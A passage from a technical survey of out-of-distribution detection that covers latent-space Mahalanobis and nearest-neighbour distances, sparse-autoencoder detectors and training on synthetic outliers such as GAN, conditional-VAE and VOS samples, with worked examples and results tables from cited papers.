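| 2 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 2.45 |
| 8 | 2.83 | 1.65 | 3.94 |
| 64 | 8.00 | 6.83 | 9.15 |

### Why high-dimensional codes lie in a thin shell

In 64 dimensions, 90% of Gaussian codes lie in a thin shell between 6.83 and 9.15 units from the centre. The density falls with radius as $e^{-r^2/2}$, while the volume at radius $r$ in $p$ dimensions grows as $r^{p-1}$. Their product peaks at $r = \sqrt{p-1}$, which is 7.94 for 64 dimensions.

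The thickness of the shell hardly changes with dimension. $D^2$ has mean $p$ and variance $2p$, so the standard deviation of $D$ is about 0.7 whether $p$ is 8 or 64. The typical radius grows as $\sqrt{p}$, so the shell becomes thinner relative to its radius. The probability that a code lies within half that radius is 22% in two dimensions and about one in 7.5 billion in 64.

A Mahalanobis detector that flags only large distances will miss an out-of-distribution input whose code lies at the exact centre of the training codes, because its distance of zero is the most normal score possible.

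Second, an outlier becomes harder to detect as the latent space gains dimensions unrelated to its abnormality. Suppose outliers vary like the training data except for a shift of $s$ standard deviations in one direction. Their average $D^2$ is $p + s^2$. For this average to reach the 95% threshold, the shift must be 2.0 standard deviations in a two-dimensional latent space, 2.7 in eight dimensions and 4.4 in 64.

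### Data with several classes

A single Gaussian describes separate clouds of points badly. In the two-cloud example, the origin lies midway between the clouds but has a Mahalanobis distance of 0. The point $(5.4, 0)$ is 3.4 units beyond the centre of the right-hand cloud, but its distance is only $5.4/\sqrt{5} = 2.41$, just inside the 95% radius, because the overall horizontal variance is 5.

When class labels are available, a detector can compute a mean for each class and a covariance matrix that all classes share, then take the distance to the nearest mean. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) defines this standard form for a classifier's feature space. The Mahalanobis++ variant first divides every feature vector by its length, so the score no longer depends on the overall strength of the activations. With one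 mean per cloud, the plain version flags $(5.4, 0)$ at a distance of 3.4 but still accepts the origin at a distance of 2.

### The 2018 test on single digits

Denouden and colleagues avoided the problem of several clumps by training each autoencoder on one MNIST digit and treating the other digits as outliers. They tried ten code lengths, from 2 to 798 numbers, and combined the two kinds of score:

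$$\text{novelty}(x) = \alpha\, D(e(x)) + \beta\, \ell(x, d(e(x)))$$

where $\ell$ is the reconstruction loss. They set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to one over the standard deviation of each score on held-out images of the training digit, so that neither score would dominate. The method used no outliers to set these weights.

| Training digit | Code length | FPR95, reconstruction error alone | FPR95, combined score |
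|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 4 | 47.4% | 33.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 72.3% | 41.3% |
| 4 | 16 | 38.6% | 25.8% |
| 5 | 2 | 27.2% | 65.6% |
| 6 | 8 | 38.0% | 28.0% |
| 7 | 4 | 39.3% | 20.9% |
| 8 | 8 | 99.8% | 62.5% |
| 9 | 8 | 50.6% | 26.3% |

Adding the distance improved detection for eight of the ten digits and lowered the average FPR95 from 41.8% to 30.8%, but it made detection much worse for the digit 5. The table uses whichever code length worked best for reconstruction error alone, which puts the combined score at a disadvantage. The combined score did best with codes of 8 to 64 numbers, and the network for the digit 5 used codes of only two numbers.

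The benefit is clearer with longer codes. With 16 numbers, the autoencoder trained on the digit 2 had an FPR95 of 100% by reconstruction error and 26.3% by the combined score. A longer code lets the network rebuild more outliers, which leaves more for the distance to detect. Adding the distance stops helping when the code is very long. With 798 numbers and the digit 0, it raised FPR95 from 50.0% to 72.6%. Part of the reason may be that a covariance matrix for 798 coordinates has over 300,000 separate entries, and MNIST has only a few thousand images of each digit from which to estimate them.

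The experiment supports using both scores together, but it is weaker evidence for using distance alone. It also covers only the easiest case for a single Gaussian, with one class of simple images per model.

### Recent uses of Mahalanobis distance

A low-dimensional latent space can work well when a physical system has few ways to vary. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) uses a VAE to decide when a particle accelerator should stop relying on a learned controller. The VAE compresses each beam profile from 16,000 numbers to a three-number code. When one magnet was moved by up to a metre in simulation, the codes followed a path out of the cloud of training codes, although the VAE had no direct information about the magnet's position. If a code's distance from that cloud passes a threshold, a slower but more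 robust controller takes over.

Saxena and Scheinker modelled the training codes as a standard Gaussian, following the VAE's prior. They give values of roughly 2 to 4 for the central training region and 5 to 6 for the furthest drift, which may be distances or, as in their switching rule, squared distances. In a three-dimensional standard Gaussian, 95% of codes lie within 2.80 of the centre, the chi-square radius. If the values are distances, the training codes are more spread out than a standard Gaussian. If they are squared, the drifted codes lie only about 2.2 to 2.4 from the centre, inside the 95% radius. The chi-square radius would be a poor threshold in both cases, and they recommend setting the threshold from the training codes, which the later section on alarm thresholds covers. Reconstruction error also rose as the magnet moved, so this test does not show that latent distance caught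 anything the error would have missed.

Performance can also vary greatly with the kind of change. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports a test of Mahalanobis distance in a classifier's feature space, using recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It outperformed other classifier-based scores on recordings with a different sampling rate, shuffled channels or a different reference electrode. It did worse than chance on recordings that had passed through a high-pass filter, which removes slow waves. This may be because filtering leaves less variation in the signal and moves the features towards the class means, where they count as normal under a one-sided distance score.

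### Distance to the nearest neighbours

The k-nearest-neighbour rule does not assume any shape for the training region. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, developed the current standard version for a classifier's feature space:

1. Compute the feature vector of every training example and divide it by its length, so that all vectors have length 1.
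2. Measure the distance from each training vector to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the others.
3. Choose a quantile of these distances as the threshold, for example the value that 95% of them fall below.
4. Normalise the feature vector of a new input in the same way, measure its distance to its $k$-th nearest training vector, and flag the input if this distance exceeds the threshold.

The distance to the $k$-th nearest training code is a rough measure of density. In $p$ dimensions, the radius that encloses $k$ training codes scales approximately as the density to the power $-1/p$. In the two-cloud example without normalisation, the density at the origin is 27% of the density at a cloud's centre, so the distance to the $k$-th neighbour is about $0.27^{-1/2} = 1.9$ times as large at the origin as there. With the single Gaussian, the origin had the lowest outlier score of any point.

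Nearest-neighbour distance should work better than distance from a fitted Gaussian when the codes form several clumps or a curved surface and there are enough training codes to cover that shape. A Gaussian is better when its shape is roughly right and data are scarce, because it uses all the codes to estimate one mean and covariance. It also needs far less storage. Denouden and colleagues rejected an earlier nearest-neighbour method for autoencoders because it had to search the whole training set for each input. Sun and colleagues answer that modern approximate search takes milliseconds even with billions of stored images.

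Sun and colleagues tested their features for normality, and every class failed. They then compared the two methods on the same classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, with $k = 50$ and 512 features.

| OOD data | FPR95, Mahalanobis | FPR95, nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, house numbers | 9.2% | 28.0% |
| LSUN, cropped scenes | 67.7% | 18.5% |
| iSUN, scenes | 6.0% | 24.7% |
| Textures | 23.2% | 26.7% |
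| Places365, scenes | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| Average | 37.9% | 29.2% |

The Gaussian model did better than nearest neighbours on three of the five datasets, even though the features failed the normality test. Nearest neighbours did better on average because they avoided the Gaussian model's very bad results on the other two. Training the classifier with a contrastive loss, which pulls examples of the same class together, improved the nearest-neighbour average to 11.1%, compared with 16.5% for a Mahalanobis method on the same features. On ImageNet, the nearest-neighbour advantage grew to about 25 percentage points.

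The normalisation step suits classifiers better than autoencoders. Sun and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour detection performed poorly on ordinary classifier features without it. In the latent space of a plain autoencoder, however, a vector's length can be what distinguishes an outlier from the training data, and normalisation removes that difference. For example, $(50, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ both become $(1, 0)$ when divided by their lengths.

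### Unfamiliar data that the classifier still gets right

Distance detectors are often used to judge whether a model's output deserves trust. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested this use on radar images of ten kinds of target. They trained 50 copies of a classifier on simulated images with heavy added noise, because the noise helped them recognise real radar images. They then applied the nearest-neighbour rule in the 256-dimensional feature space, with a threshold meant to reject 1% of familiar data. The table gives the ranges across four representative copies, with $k = 1$.

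| Test images | Flagged as outliers | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| New simulated images with the same noise | 1.3–1.6% | 93.7–96.1% |
| Simulated images without noise | 48.3–92.0% | 91.0–99.1% |
| Real images | 15.8–32.1% | 69.0–87.2% |
| Real images from a higher angle | 81.6–95.6% | 26.3–80.7% |
| Photographs of objects, or random noise | 100% | No correct class |

The noise-free images came from a different distribution, so the detector correctly flagged many of them, but the classifiers still labeled them accurately. On the images from a higher angle, the copy that flagged the most inputs was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection is not a good proxy for classification performance. Raising $k$ to 10 or 100 did not change the overall pattern.

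The detector did better on real images than that conclusion suggests. All four copies were 10 to 24 percentage points less accurate on the images they flagged. Across the 50 copies, this was also the only dataset where the share of unflagged images had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy, though a modest one (0.36 for $k = 1$). Distance carried some information about errors, but not enough to predict accuracy on a new kind of data.

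### Compressing the codes on a hypersphere

The concentration of codes in a thin shell also limits nearest-neighbour methods. Ascarate and colleagues note that two random codes from a high-dimensional Gaussian are almost always nearly perpendicular. With 64 dimensions, the distance between them is about 11.3, with a standard deviation of only about 1. Most training codes are therefore almost equally far from one another, so distance does little to distinguish an outlier.

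To fix this, they change where the VAE puts the codes. They describe each code by a radius and $n-1$ angles and replace the usual KL penalty with one that holds the radius near $\sqrt{n}$ and pushes the cosine of every angle towards 1. This gathers the codes into a small region around one pole of the sphere. Shrinking the angles reduces the volume much more than shrinking the radius does. In 20 dimensions, cutting every angle by 1% leaves about 15% of the volume by their small-angle approximation, whereas cutting the radius by 1% leaves 83%.

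The detector scores an input by its average distance to the three nearest training codes. Ascarate and colleagues tested it without class labels on unusual terrain in Mars rover images and on galaxies that volunteers had marked as odd.

| Score | AUROC, Mars | AUROC, galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours in raw pixels | 66.9% | 74.0% |
| Autoencoder, reconstruction error | 61.7% | 70.9% |
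| Autoencoder, nearest neighbours in latent space | 68.1% | 75.4% |
| Ordinary VAE, reconstruction error | 65.3% | 73.0% |
| Ordinary VAE, nearest neighbours in latent space | 66.4% | 74.1% |
| Hyperspherical VAE, nearest neighbours in latent space | 76.4% | 78.9% |

Latent distance outperformed reconstruction error in all four direct comparisons on the same networks. The margins were small for the ordinary VAE, however, and neither ordinary latent space improved on raw pixels by more than 1.4 points. Compression made a larger difference, but it did not help at every threshold. On galaxies, FPR95 was 80% for the hyperspherical VAE and 72% for the plain autoencoder's latent distance.

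With class labels, the method forms one island per class. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it reached an FPR95 of 23.2%, compared with 50.1% for the best published method in the comparison, though their AUROCs were nearly identical. On a harder test with closely related ImageNet classes, its FPR95 was 78.8%. The size of the improvement on CIFAR is hard to judge because Ascarate and colleagues could not reproduce the published nearest-neighbour result with their own encoder. They got an FPR95 of 90.0%, compared with the published 58.3%. Training was also 32% slower per pass through the data with 200 latent dimensions.

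### Sparse codes from a trained network

Two detectors from 2026 apply a sparse autoencoder to the activations of a frozen image classifier. A sparse autoencoder's code is longer than its input, but only a few coordinates can be active at once. The top-$k$ version keeps the $k$ largest coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Training the autoencoder to reconstruct activations under this limit tends to produce separate coordinates for separate visual patterns, and examples of one class tend to activate the same coordinates.

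Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, applied this to a vision transformer, a network that gathers its information about an image into one summary vector. Their autoencoder expands this vector from 768 numbers to 7,680 and keeps 128 of them. The score works as follows:

1. Average the sparse codes of each class's training images to obtain a class profile.
2. For a new image, find the class that the classifier predicts, and keep only the 15% of coordinates that are largest in that class's profile.
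3. Divide the kept part of the image's code by its sum to give $P$, and do the same for the profile to give $Q$.
4. Compute the KL divergence $\sum_i P_i \log(P_i/Q_i)$, and treat a large value as a sign of an outlier.

Suppose the profile is $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. A familiar image with $(0.55, 0.35, 0.10)$ scores 0.006, while an outlier with the flatter pattern $(0.34, 0.33, 0.33)$ scores 0.23. Oh and colleagues found that outliers activate the main coordinates of their predicted class, which explains the classifier's mistake, but more weakly and more evenly than real members do. Dividing by the sum discards the difference in strength, so the score relies on the difference in evenness.

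With ImageNet as the ID data, this detector averaged an FPR95 of 41.0% over five OOD datasets, compared with 44.4% for ordinary Mahalanobis distance and 47.4% for nearest neighbours. In the supplementary results, however, Mahalanobis++, which adds a single normalisation step instead of a sparse code, did better on the same network and datasets. Its FPR95 averaged 39.5%, and its AUROC was 88.7%, compared with 87.3% for this detector.

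In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of several layers of an image classifier. For each layer, their detector computes the cosine similarity between an image's code and the mean code of its predicted class, then flags the image if the average similarity across layers is low. Cosine similarity compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. With a vision transformer, the detector's FPR95 averaged 26.4% over eight OOD datasets, compared with 35.2% for Mahalanobis distance. With ResNet-50, an older type of network, its FPR95 was 30.5%, compared with 29.3% for a rival method.

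Karmacharya and colleagues did not compare their detector with Mahalanobis++. On the five datasets that both papers used, their detector averages 38.8%, while Oh and colleagues measured 39.5% for Mahalanobis++ on the same type of transformer. These figures come from separate experiments, so the difference is too small to favour either method.

Much of the improvement may come from using several layers. Blurred or otherwise corrupted images stood out more in early layers than in the last one, and adding earlier layers improved the results on every dataset. The nearest-neighbour method gained more from the extra layers than the sparse method did, but still performed worse overall. Findings also differ on how best to compare sparse codes. Karmacharya and colleagues found cosine similarity the best measure, whereas Oh and colleagues found that it raised FPR95 from 41.0% to 57.5%. Both results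 can be right, because the two groups applied it to different parts of the code and different layers.

Sparse codes have two practical advantages over nearest neighbours. The detector stores one mean per class and layer instead of the whole training set, and people can inspect what a coordinate responds to. Karmacharya and colleagues had a vision-language model label each coordinate from the 25 training images that activated it most. The labels of the active coordinates fitted familiar images better than outliers, which can help an engineer see what made an image unusual.

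The number of active coordinates can also be a signal if the autoencoder does not fix it in advance. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) applies this idea to a language model, combining the number of active coordinates with the reconstruction error. An unfamiliar input is expected to need more patterns to describe it, and to be described poorly even with them. A top-$k$ autoencoder cannot provide this signal, because it never has more than $k$ active coordinates for any input.

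## Training a detector on artificial outliers drawn from latent space

Detectors based on reconstruction error or latent distance learn only from the training data and use a formula to classify inputs as unusual. The alternative is to generate synthetic outliers around the training data and train a network to tell the two apart. The network can learn a boundary of almost any shape and use evidence that either score alone would miss. In the earlier linear example, reconstruction error detects only $(1, 5)$ and latent distance only $(50, 0)$, but a network trained on outliers of both kinds could learn to reject both. This approach needs no real outliers, and scoring a new input takes one pass through the network.

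### Why class regions extend without limit

The case for training on outliers starts with what a classifier does far from its training data. Many classifiers use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into a finite number of pieces and is linear on each, apart from a constant. Some of the pieces must stretch to infinity. On one of these, the output for class $k$ at the point $\alpha x$ is

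$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\langle v_k, x\rangle + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for that piece. As $\alpha$ grows, the class with the largest slope $\langle v_k, x\rangle$ pulls ahead of the others, and its probability approaches 1. If two classes have outputs $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, the classifier's confidence in the first is 73% at $\alpha = 1$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 10$.

In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2019), Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues credit this result to Hein and colleagues. It fails only in directions where several classes tie for the largest slope, and ordinary training does nothing to produce such ties. The limit does not strictly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded. But confidence is high even when one output leads the others by a moderate margin. With two classes, a lead of 5 gives a confidence of 99.3%.

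Training with labelled outliers can close these regions. If the classifier has an additional outlier class with the largest slope on every unbounded piece, it assigns all sufficiently distant inputs to that class. Vernekar and colleagues expect this when the outliers closely surround the training data, but they have no proof that training will reach such a solution.

### Outliers from a generative adversarial network

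Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, produced the outliers with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN consists of a generator, which turns random latent vectors into images, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish those images from real ones. The generator normally learns to imitate the training data. To obtain images just outside the training data instead, Lee and colleagues added a term to its loss:

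$$\min_G \max_D\ \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\mathcal{U}\,\Vert\,P(y\mid x))\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{data}}\big[\log D(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}\big[\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that $x$ is real, $P(y\mid x)$ is the classifier's output, and $\mathcal{U}$ gives every class the same probability. The first term favours images to which the classifier assigns nearly equal class probabilities, which drives the generator out of the class regions. The other two terms are the ordinary GAN loss, which keeps the images close to the training data. The classifier trains at the same time, learning to label real images correctly and to give all classes equal probability on generated ones. The detector then flags any input whose largest class probability is low.

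The table gives FPR95 for an ordinary classifier, for one trained on GAN outliers, and for one trained on a real dataset as outliers.

| ID data | OOD data | Ordinary training | GAN outliers | Real outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 9.9% | 0.1% (used in training) |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 51.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 53.7% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.3% | 74.6% | 0.2% (used in training) |
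| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 86.4% | 65.0% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 86.0% | 60.9% | 89.5% |

The CIFAR-10 results are the best evidence for generating outliers. A classifier trained to reject house numbers rejected almost all of them but became slightly worse at rejecting other photographs. Training on GAN outliers improved detection on all three OOD datasets without reducing classification accuracy. However, the CIFAR-10 classifier still accepted most outliers, and Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to choose the training settings, so the method had some access to the outliers it was tested on.

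The argument that training on outliers closes the class regions also requires the outliers to surround the data. Lee and colleagues plotted a two-dimensional example in which the generated points lay along the edges of two Gaussian clouds. But they had first trained the classifier on outliers sampled from a box around the clouds, so its outputs already contained information about the edges that the generator could use.

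Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment without this preparation, using clouds centred at $(-10, 0)$ and $(10, 0)$. After much tuning, the generated points lay close to the data but covered only part of the boundary. They saw the same problem with data on two opposite patches of a sphere. They suspect the loss causes this, because it rewards points with uncertain classifications near the data but does not require the generator to cover all of them.

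This evidence consists of plots of toy data, and neither group measured coverage for images. A test in Lee and colleagues' appendix gives some indirect support. They added a penalty for generated images that resemble one another. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, this lowered FPR95 from 65.0% to 55.2% on TinyImageNet and from 60.9% to 50.9% on LSUN, but raised it from 74.6% to 86.8% on SVHN.

### Outliers on and off the decoder's surface

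To cover more of the boundary, Vernekar and colleagues replaced the GAN with a conditional VAE in their second 2019 paper, on detection via generation. A conditional VAE is an autoencoder whose encoder and decoder also receive the class label. The decoder's outputs form a surface in input space. Outliers can lie off that surface or on it but beyond the training examples, and the method generates both kinds.

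The off-manifold outliers start from a training image $x$ with latent code $z$. The Jacobian $J$ of the decoder $d$ at this code is a matrix that records how fast each output pixel changes with each latent coordinate:

$$J = \frac{\partial d(z)}{\partial z}$$

For MNIST it has 784 rows and 8 columns. The columns point along the surface, so a direction $v$ is perpendicular to the surface when $J^\top v = 0$. The set of all such directions is the left null space of $J$, which here has $784 - 8 = 776$ dimensions. The method picks a random direction of length 1 from this set and moves the image along it:

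$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta v, \qquad \beta \sim \text{Uniform}(0.1,\ 1.0)$$

In the linear example, the decoder maps $t$ to $(t, 0)$, so the perpendicular directions are up and down. The training point $(1, 0)$ might become $(1, 0.5)$. For digit images the changes are faint. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of length $\beta$ produces a root-mean-square change of $\beta/28$ across the 784 pixels, which is at most 3.6% of the range. The change falls mostly on the background, which varies least among training images.

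The on-manifold outliers come from the latent space, one class at a time:

1. Encode the training images of the class, and compute the mean $\hat\mu$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma$ of their codes.
2. Find the Mahalanobis radius $r$ that encloses 95% of the class's codes.
3. Draw new codes uniformly from the surface of the ellipsoid $(z-\hat\mu)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu) = r^2$.
4. Decode them into images.

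For Gaussian codes in eight dimensions, $r$ would be 3.94, the chi-square radius given earlier. In the two-cloud example, the outliers for the right-hand class would lie on a circle of radius 2.45 around $(2, 0)$, at points such as $(4.45, 0)$. The decoded images have altered digit strokes, whereas the off-manifold outliers have altered backgrounds.

Vernekar and colleagues then train a classifier on the real images and both kinds of outlier, with one extra class for the outliers. Each outlier has a tenth of the weight of a real image in the loss. The detector can score an input by the probability of the outlier class or by how low the highest ordinary class probability is. They report whichever score did better, usually the outlier probability.

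The table compares the method with six detectors by FPR95. The GAN method, ODIN, and Mahalanobis distance in feature space each have a separate column. ODIN rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly alters the input before taking the largest probability. The last column gives the best result from three scores based on the classifier's uncertainty.

| ID data | OOD data | Autoencoder outliers | GAN outliers | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Best uncertainty score |
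|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 1.6% | 31.0% | 25.7% | 31.2% | 22.0% |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.4% | 94.2% | 1.6% |
| Digits 0–4 | Handwritten letters | 3.7% | 22.1% | 26.4% | 12.9% | 21.4% |
| Digits 0–4 | Digits 5–9 | 23.0% | 21.9% | 20.4% | 50.0% | 15.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 4.1% | 87.4% | 70.2% | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| Clothing classes 0–4 | Clothing classes 5–9 | 19.7% | 55.8% | 29.2% | 75.8% | 32.8% |

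The new method accepted 1.6% of the handwritten letters from the EMNIST collection, while all six rival methods accepted at least 22%. It also performed more consistently than any of them. Mahalanobis distance, for example, was slightly better at detecting digits when trained on clothing, but accepted 94.2% of the clothing images when trained on digits.

The method had no advantage on digits 5 to 9. Its FPR95 was 23.0%, compared with 20.4% for ODIN and 18.2% for the simplest baseline, the largest class probability of a classifier trained without outliers. Some unfamiliar digits may lie so close to the training digits that a boundary around the training digits includes them. A general difficulty with held-out classes probably doesn't explain the result, because the method worked on the same kind of split with clothing.

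Vernekar and colleagues tuned their method in a way that makes its results look better than they would in practice. They chose the settings for the MNIST experiments using NotMNIST, which contains printed letters, and those for the clothing experiments using EMNIST letters. Both datasets are also among the test outliers, so the method's scores on them are not independent tests. Tuning on printed letters may also have helped with handwritten ones. However, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector also had an advantage, since they had a setting tuned separately for every OOD dataset.

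Vernekar and colleagues tested only small greyscale images and left CIFAR and ImageNet to future work. The number of perpendicular directions grows with image size. They acknowledge that covering all 776 directions for MNIST would take many samples per training image, although a few were enough in their tests. A 32 × 32 colour image has 3,072 values and would have about four times as many directions. They also never varied the 95% radius or reported results for either kind of outlier alone, so we cannot tell from the experiment which part of the method produced the improvement.

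### Outliers from the edge of the latent codes

A detector that takes latent codes as input can train on artificial outliers without decoding them into images. Ramírez Rivera, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection based on Zero-Shot Outlier Synthesis and Hierarchical Feature Distillation*, trained a classifier on the codes. They represented each image with its raw pixels and two sets of hand-designed features, one for edge directions and one for local texture. A separate autoencoder compressed each representation, and a VAE combined the results into a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, in two to six dimensions.

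The method next selects the clouds at the outskirts of the data and samples from their tails. Ramírez Rivera and colleagues tried two selection rules. The ellipsoid rule counts, in each of the $p$ coordinates, how many standard deviations $s$ separate the cloud's mean from the average $m$ of all the means. It selects the cloud if the squares of these numbers add up to at least $\alpha$:

$$\Big(\frac{\mu_1-m_1}{s_1}\Big)^2 + \dots + \Big(\frac{\mu_p-m_p}{s_p}\Big)^2 \ge \alpha$$

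The length rule selects a cloud if the length of $\mu$ differs from the average length by at least $\alpha$ standard deviations. From each selected cloud, the method then draws outliers

$$y = \mu + \beta\sigma\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets how far into the tail to go. In each coordinate, $\beta$ takes the sign that points away from the overall mean. Suppose that mean is at the origin and a selected cloud has mean $(3, -1)$ and standard deviation 0.2 in both directions. With $\beta$ of size 3 and noise of $(1, 0.5)$, the outlier is $(3.6, -1.3)$. A support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, learns to separate these points from the means of the training clouds.

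Ramírez Rivera and colleagues compared the method with one-class detectors trained without outliers and with networks of the same design trained on real outliers, whose performance they treat as an upper bound. The table gives AUROC when a fifth of the test images were outliers. The face images come from Extended Yale B, and the photographs of household objects come from Coil-100.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Faces | Objects |
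|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, no outliers | 50.4% | 67.1% | 72.8% |
| Synthetic outliers, ellipsoid rule | 88.3% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Synthetic outliers, length rule | 91.5% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| VAE, real outliers | 93.7% | 98.7% | 99.7% |

On these datasets, synthetic outliers provided most of the benefit of real ones. An ablation on the faces suggests that the variety of the outliers matters as much as their presence. With one person as the ID data, AUROC was 97.6% with randomly drawn outliers, but 60.1% with the noise fixed at 1, which made each selected cloud produce the same outlier every time. This fits the criticism of the GAN method, since a few repeated outliers leave most of the boundary uncovered.

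The selection rule can also change the result considerably. On photographs of skin lesions, with ordinary moles as the ID data, the length rule averaged 87.2% and the ellipsoid rule 72.5%, which is below the 77.9% that a VAE achieved by reconstruction error. Ramírez Rivera and colleagues found that no rule was consistently best across datasets.

The ellipsoid rule defines the outskirts loosely. If the means followed a Gaussian distribution, $\alpha = 2$, the strictest value tested, would select 37% of the means in two dimensions and 92% in six. Most of the synthetic outliers could then start from fairly ordinary codes, and only the random step would separate them from the training data. The length rule would select roughly 5% at the same setting. But it also selects codes unusually close to the origin, and with so few dimensions the middle of the data is not empty.

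### Outliers in a classifier's feature space

Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, moved the sampling into a classifier's feature space, where it needs no generative model. VOS stands for virtual outlier synthesis. It assumes that the features $h(x)$ of each class $k$ follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and a covariance shared by all classes:

$$h(x)\mid y=k\ \sim\ \mathcal{N}(\mu_k, \Sigma)$$

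This is the same model that the class-based Mahalanobis detector uses. During training, VOS keeps a queue of recent examples from each class, up to 1,000 in the main experiment, and estimates the means and covariance from it. It then samples points from each class's Gaussian and accepts as outliers only those whose density is below a sampling threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\mathcal{V}_k = \big\{\,v \sim \mathcal{N}(\hat\mu_k, \hat\Sigma)\ :\ \mathcal{N}(v;\hat\mu_k,\hat\Sigma) < \epsilon\,\big\}$$

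Du and colleagues drew 10,000 points for each class and kept only the least likely one. The kept points don't need to be decoded, because the classifier's last layer can process them like any other feature vector.

The training target is a quantity called the free energy. If $f_k(v)$ is the classifier's output for class $k$ before conversion to probabilities, the energy is

$$E(v) = -\log\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(v)}$$

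An input that activates some class strongly has a low energy. Outputs of $(8, 1, 0)$ give an energy of about $-8.0$, and outputs of $(0.5, 0.2, 0.1)$ give about $-1.4$. A small network $\varphi$ transforms the energy, and the probability that an input is in-distribution is $1/(1+e^{\varphi(E)})$. The outlier loss is then ordinary two-class logistic loss on synthetic outliers $v$ and real examples $x$:

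$$L_{\text{outlier}} = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-\varphi(E(v))}}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[-\log\frac{e^{-\varphi(E(x))}}{1+e^{-\varphi(E(x))}}\right]$$

The network $\varphi$ matters because outliers can lie on both sides of a class. Suppose there is one class, its output equals a single feature, and the training examples have a feature value of 5. Outliers at 2 and 8 have energies of $-2$ and $-8$, on either side of the training examples' energy of $-5$. No single cut-off on the energy separates both outliers from the training examples, but a nonlinear $\varphi$ can.

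Du and colleagues added this loss to the normal training loss two-thirds of the way through training, with a weight of 0.1. Starting earlier generally gave worse results, which they attribute to the features not yet separating the classes well enough to fit Gaussians. Too large a weight was also harmful. In a test on noisy versions of the training domain's images, the largest weight they tried raised FPR95 from 54.7% to 99.3%.

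The main tests used object detection, in which a network draws boxes around objects and names them. The outlier detector decides whether each box contains an object of a known kind. The ID data were either PASCAL VOC (everyday photographs) or BDD-100k (driving scenes), and the outliers were objects of other kinds from MS-COCO. A separate test used whole-image classification on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over six OOD datasets. All figures are FPR95.

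| Method | PASCAL VOC | Driving scenes | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score, no outliers in training | 56.9% | 60.1% | 33.0% |
| GAN outliers | 60.9% | 57.0% | 37.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.5% | 57.7% | 37.1% |
| Best rival method | 56.9% | 47.1% | 27.3% |
| VOS | 47.5% | 44.3% | 24.9% |

VOS performed best in all three tests and reduced accuracy on the main task by no more than a fraction of a point. It beat the best rival by 9.4 percentage points on PASCAL VOC, but by only two to three points in the other tests and 0.7 points with another network on CIFAR-10. On that network, the GAN method's FPR95 rose to 83.7%, far worse than the 48.7% of a plain classifier scored by its largest probability. This supports the complaint that GAN outliers are unreliable. Du and colleagues also analysed their settings on images with added speckle noise, which they kept separate from the test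 outliers.

With PASCAL VOC as the ID data, training on VOS outliers gave an AUROC of 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for the energy score without any outliers. Pure Gaussian noise in feature space gave 86.0%, nearly half of that improvement, and careful sampling of the class boundaries added the rest. Noise added to real features gave only 68.0%, probably because many such points stay among the training data. Training on real outliers from another image collection reached 90.2%, only slightly more than VOS.

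VOS's CIFAR-10 result is no longer strong. Later in 2022, Sun and colleagues' contrastively trained nearest-neighbour detector had less than half the FPR95 of VOS, although they used a different network and only five OOD datasets. Their normality tests also cast doubt on the Gaussian assumption behind VOS, at least for the features they tested.

In *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning*, Du (2025) presents VOS and its successor, Dream-OOD. Dream-OOD samples outliers in a latent space linked to text, then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to turn them into images people can inspect.

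### Uniform output, extra class or energy

These methods differ both in where the outliers come from and in what they train the classifier to do with them. The table lists the three training targets for a classifier with $K$ ordinary classes.

| Training target | Loss on a synthetic outlier $v$ | Sign of an outlier at test time |
|---|---|---|
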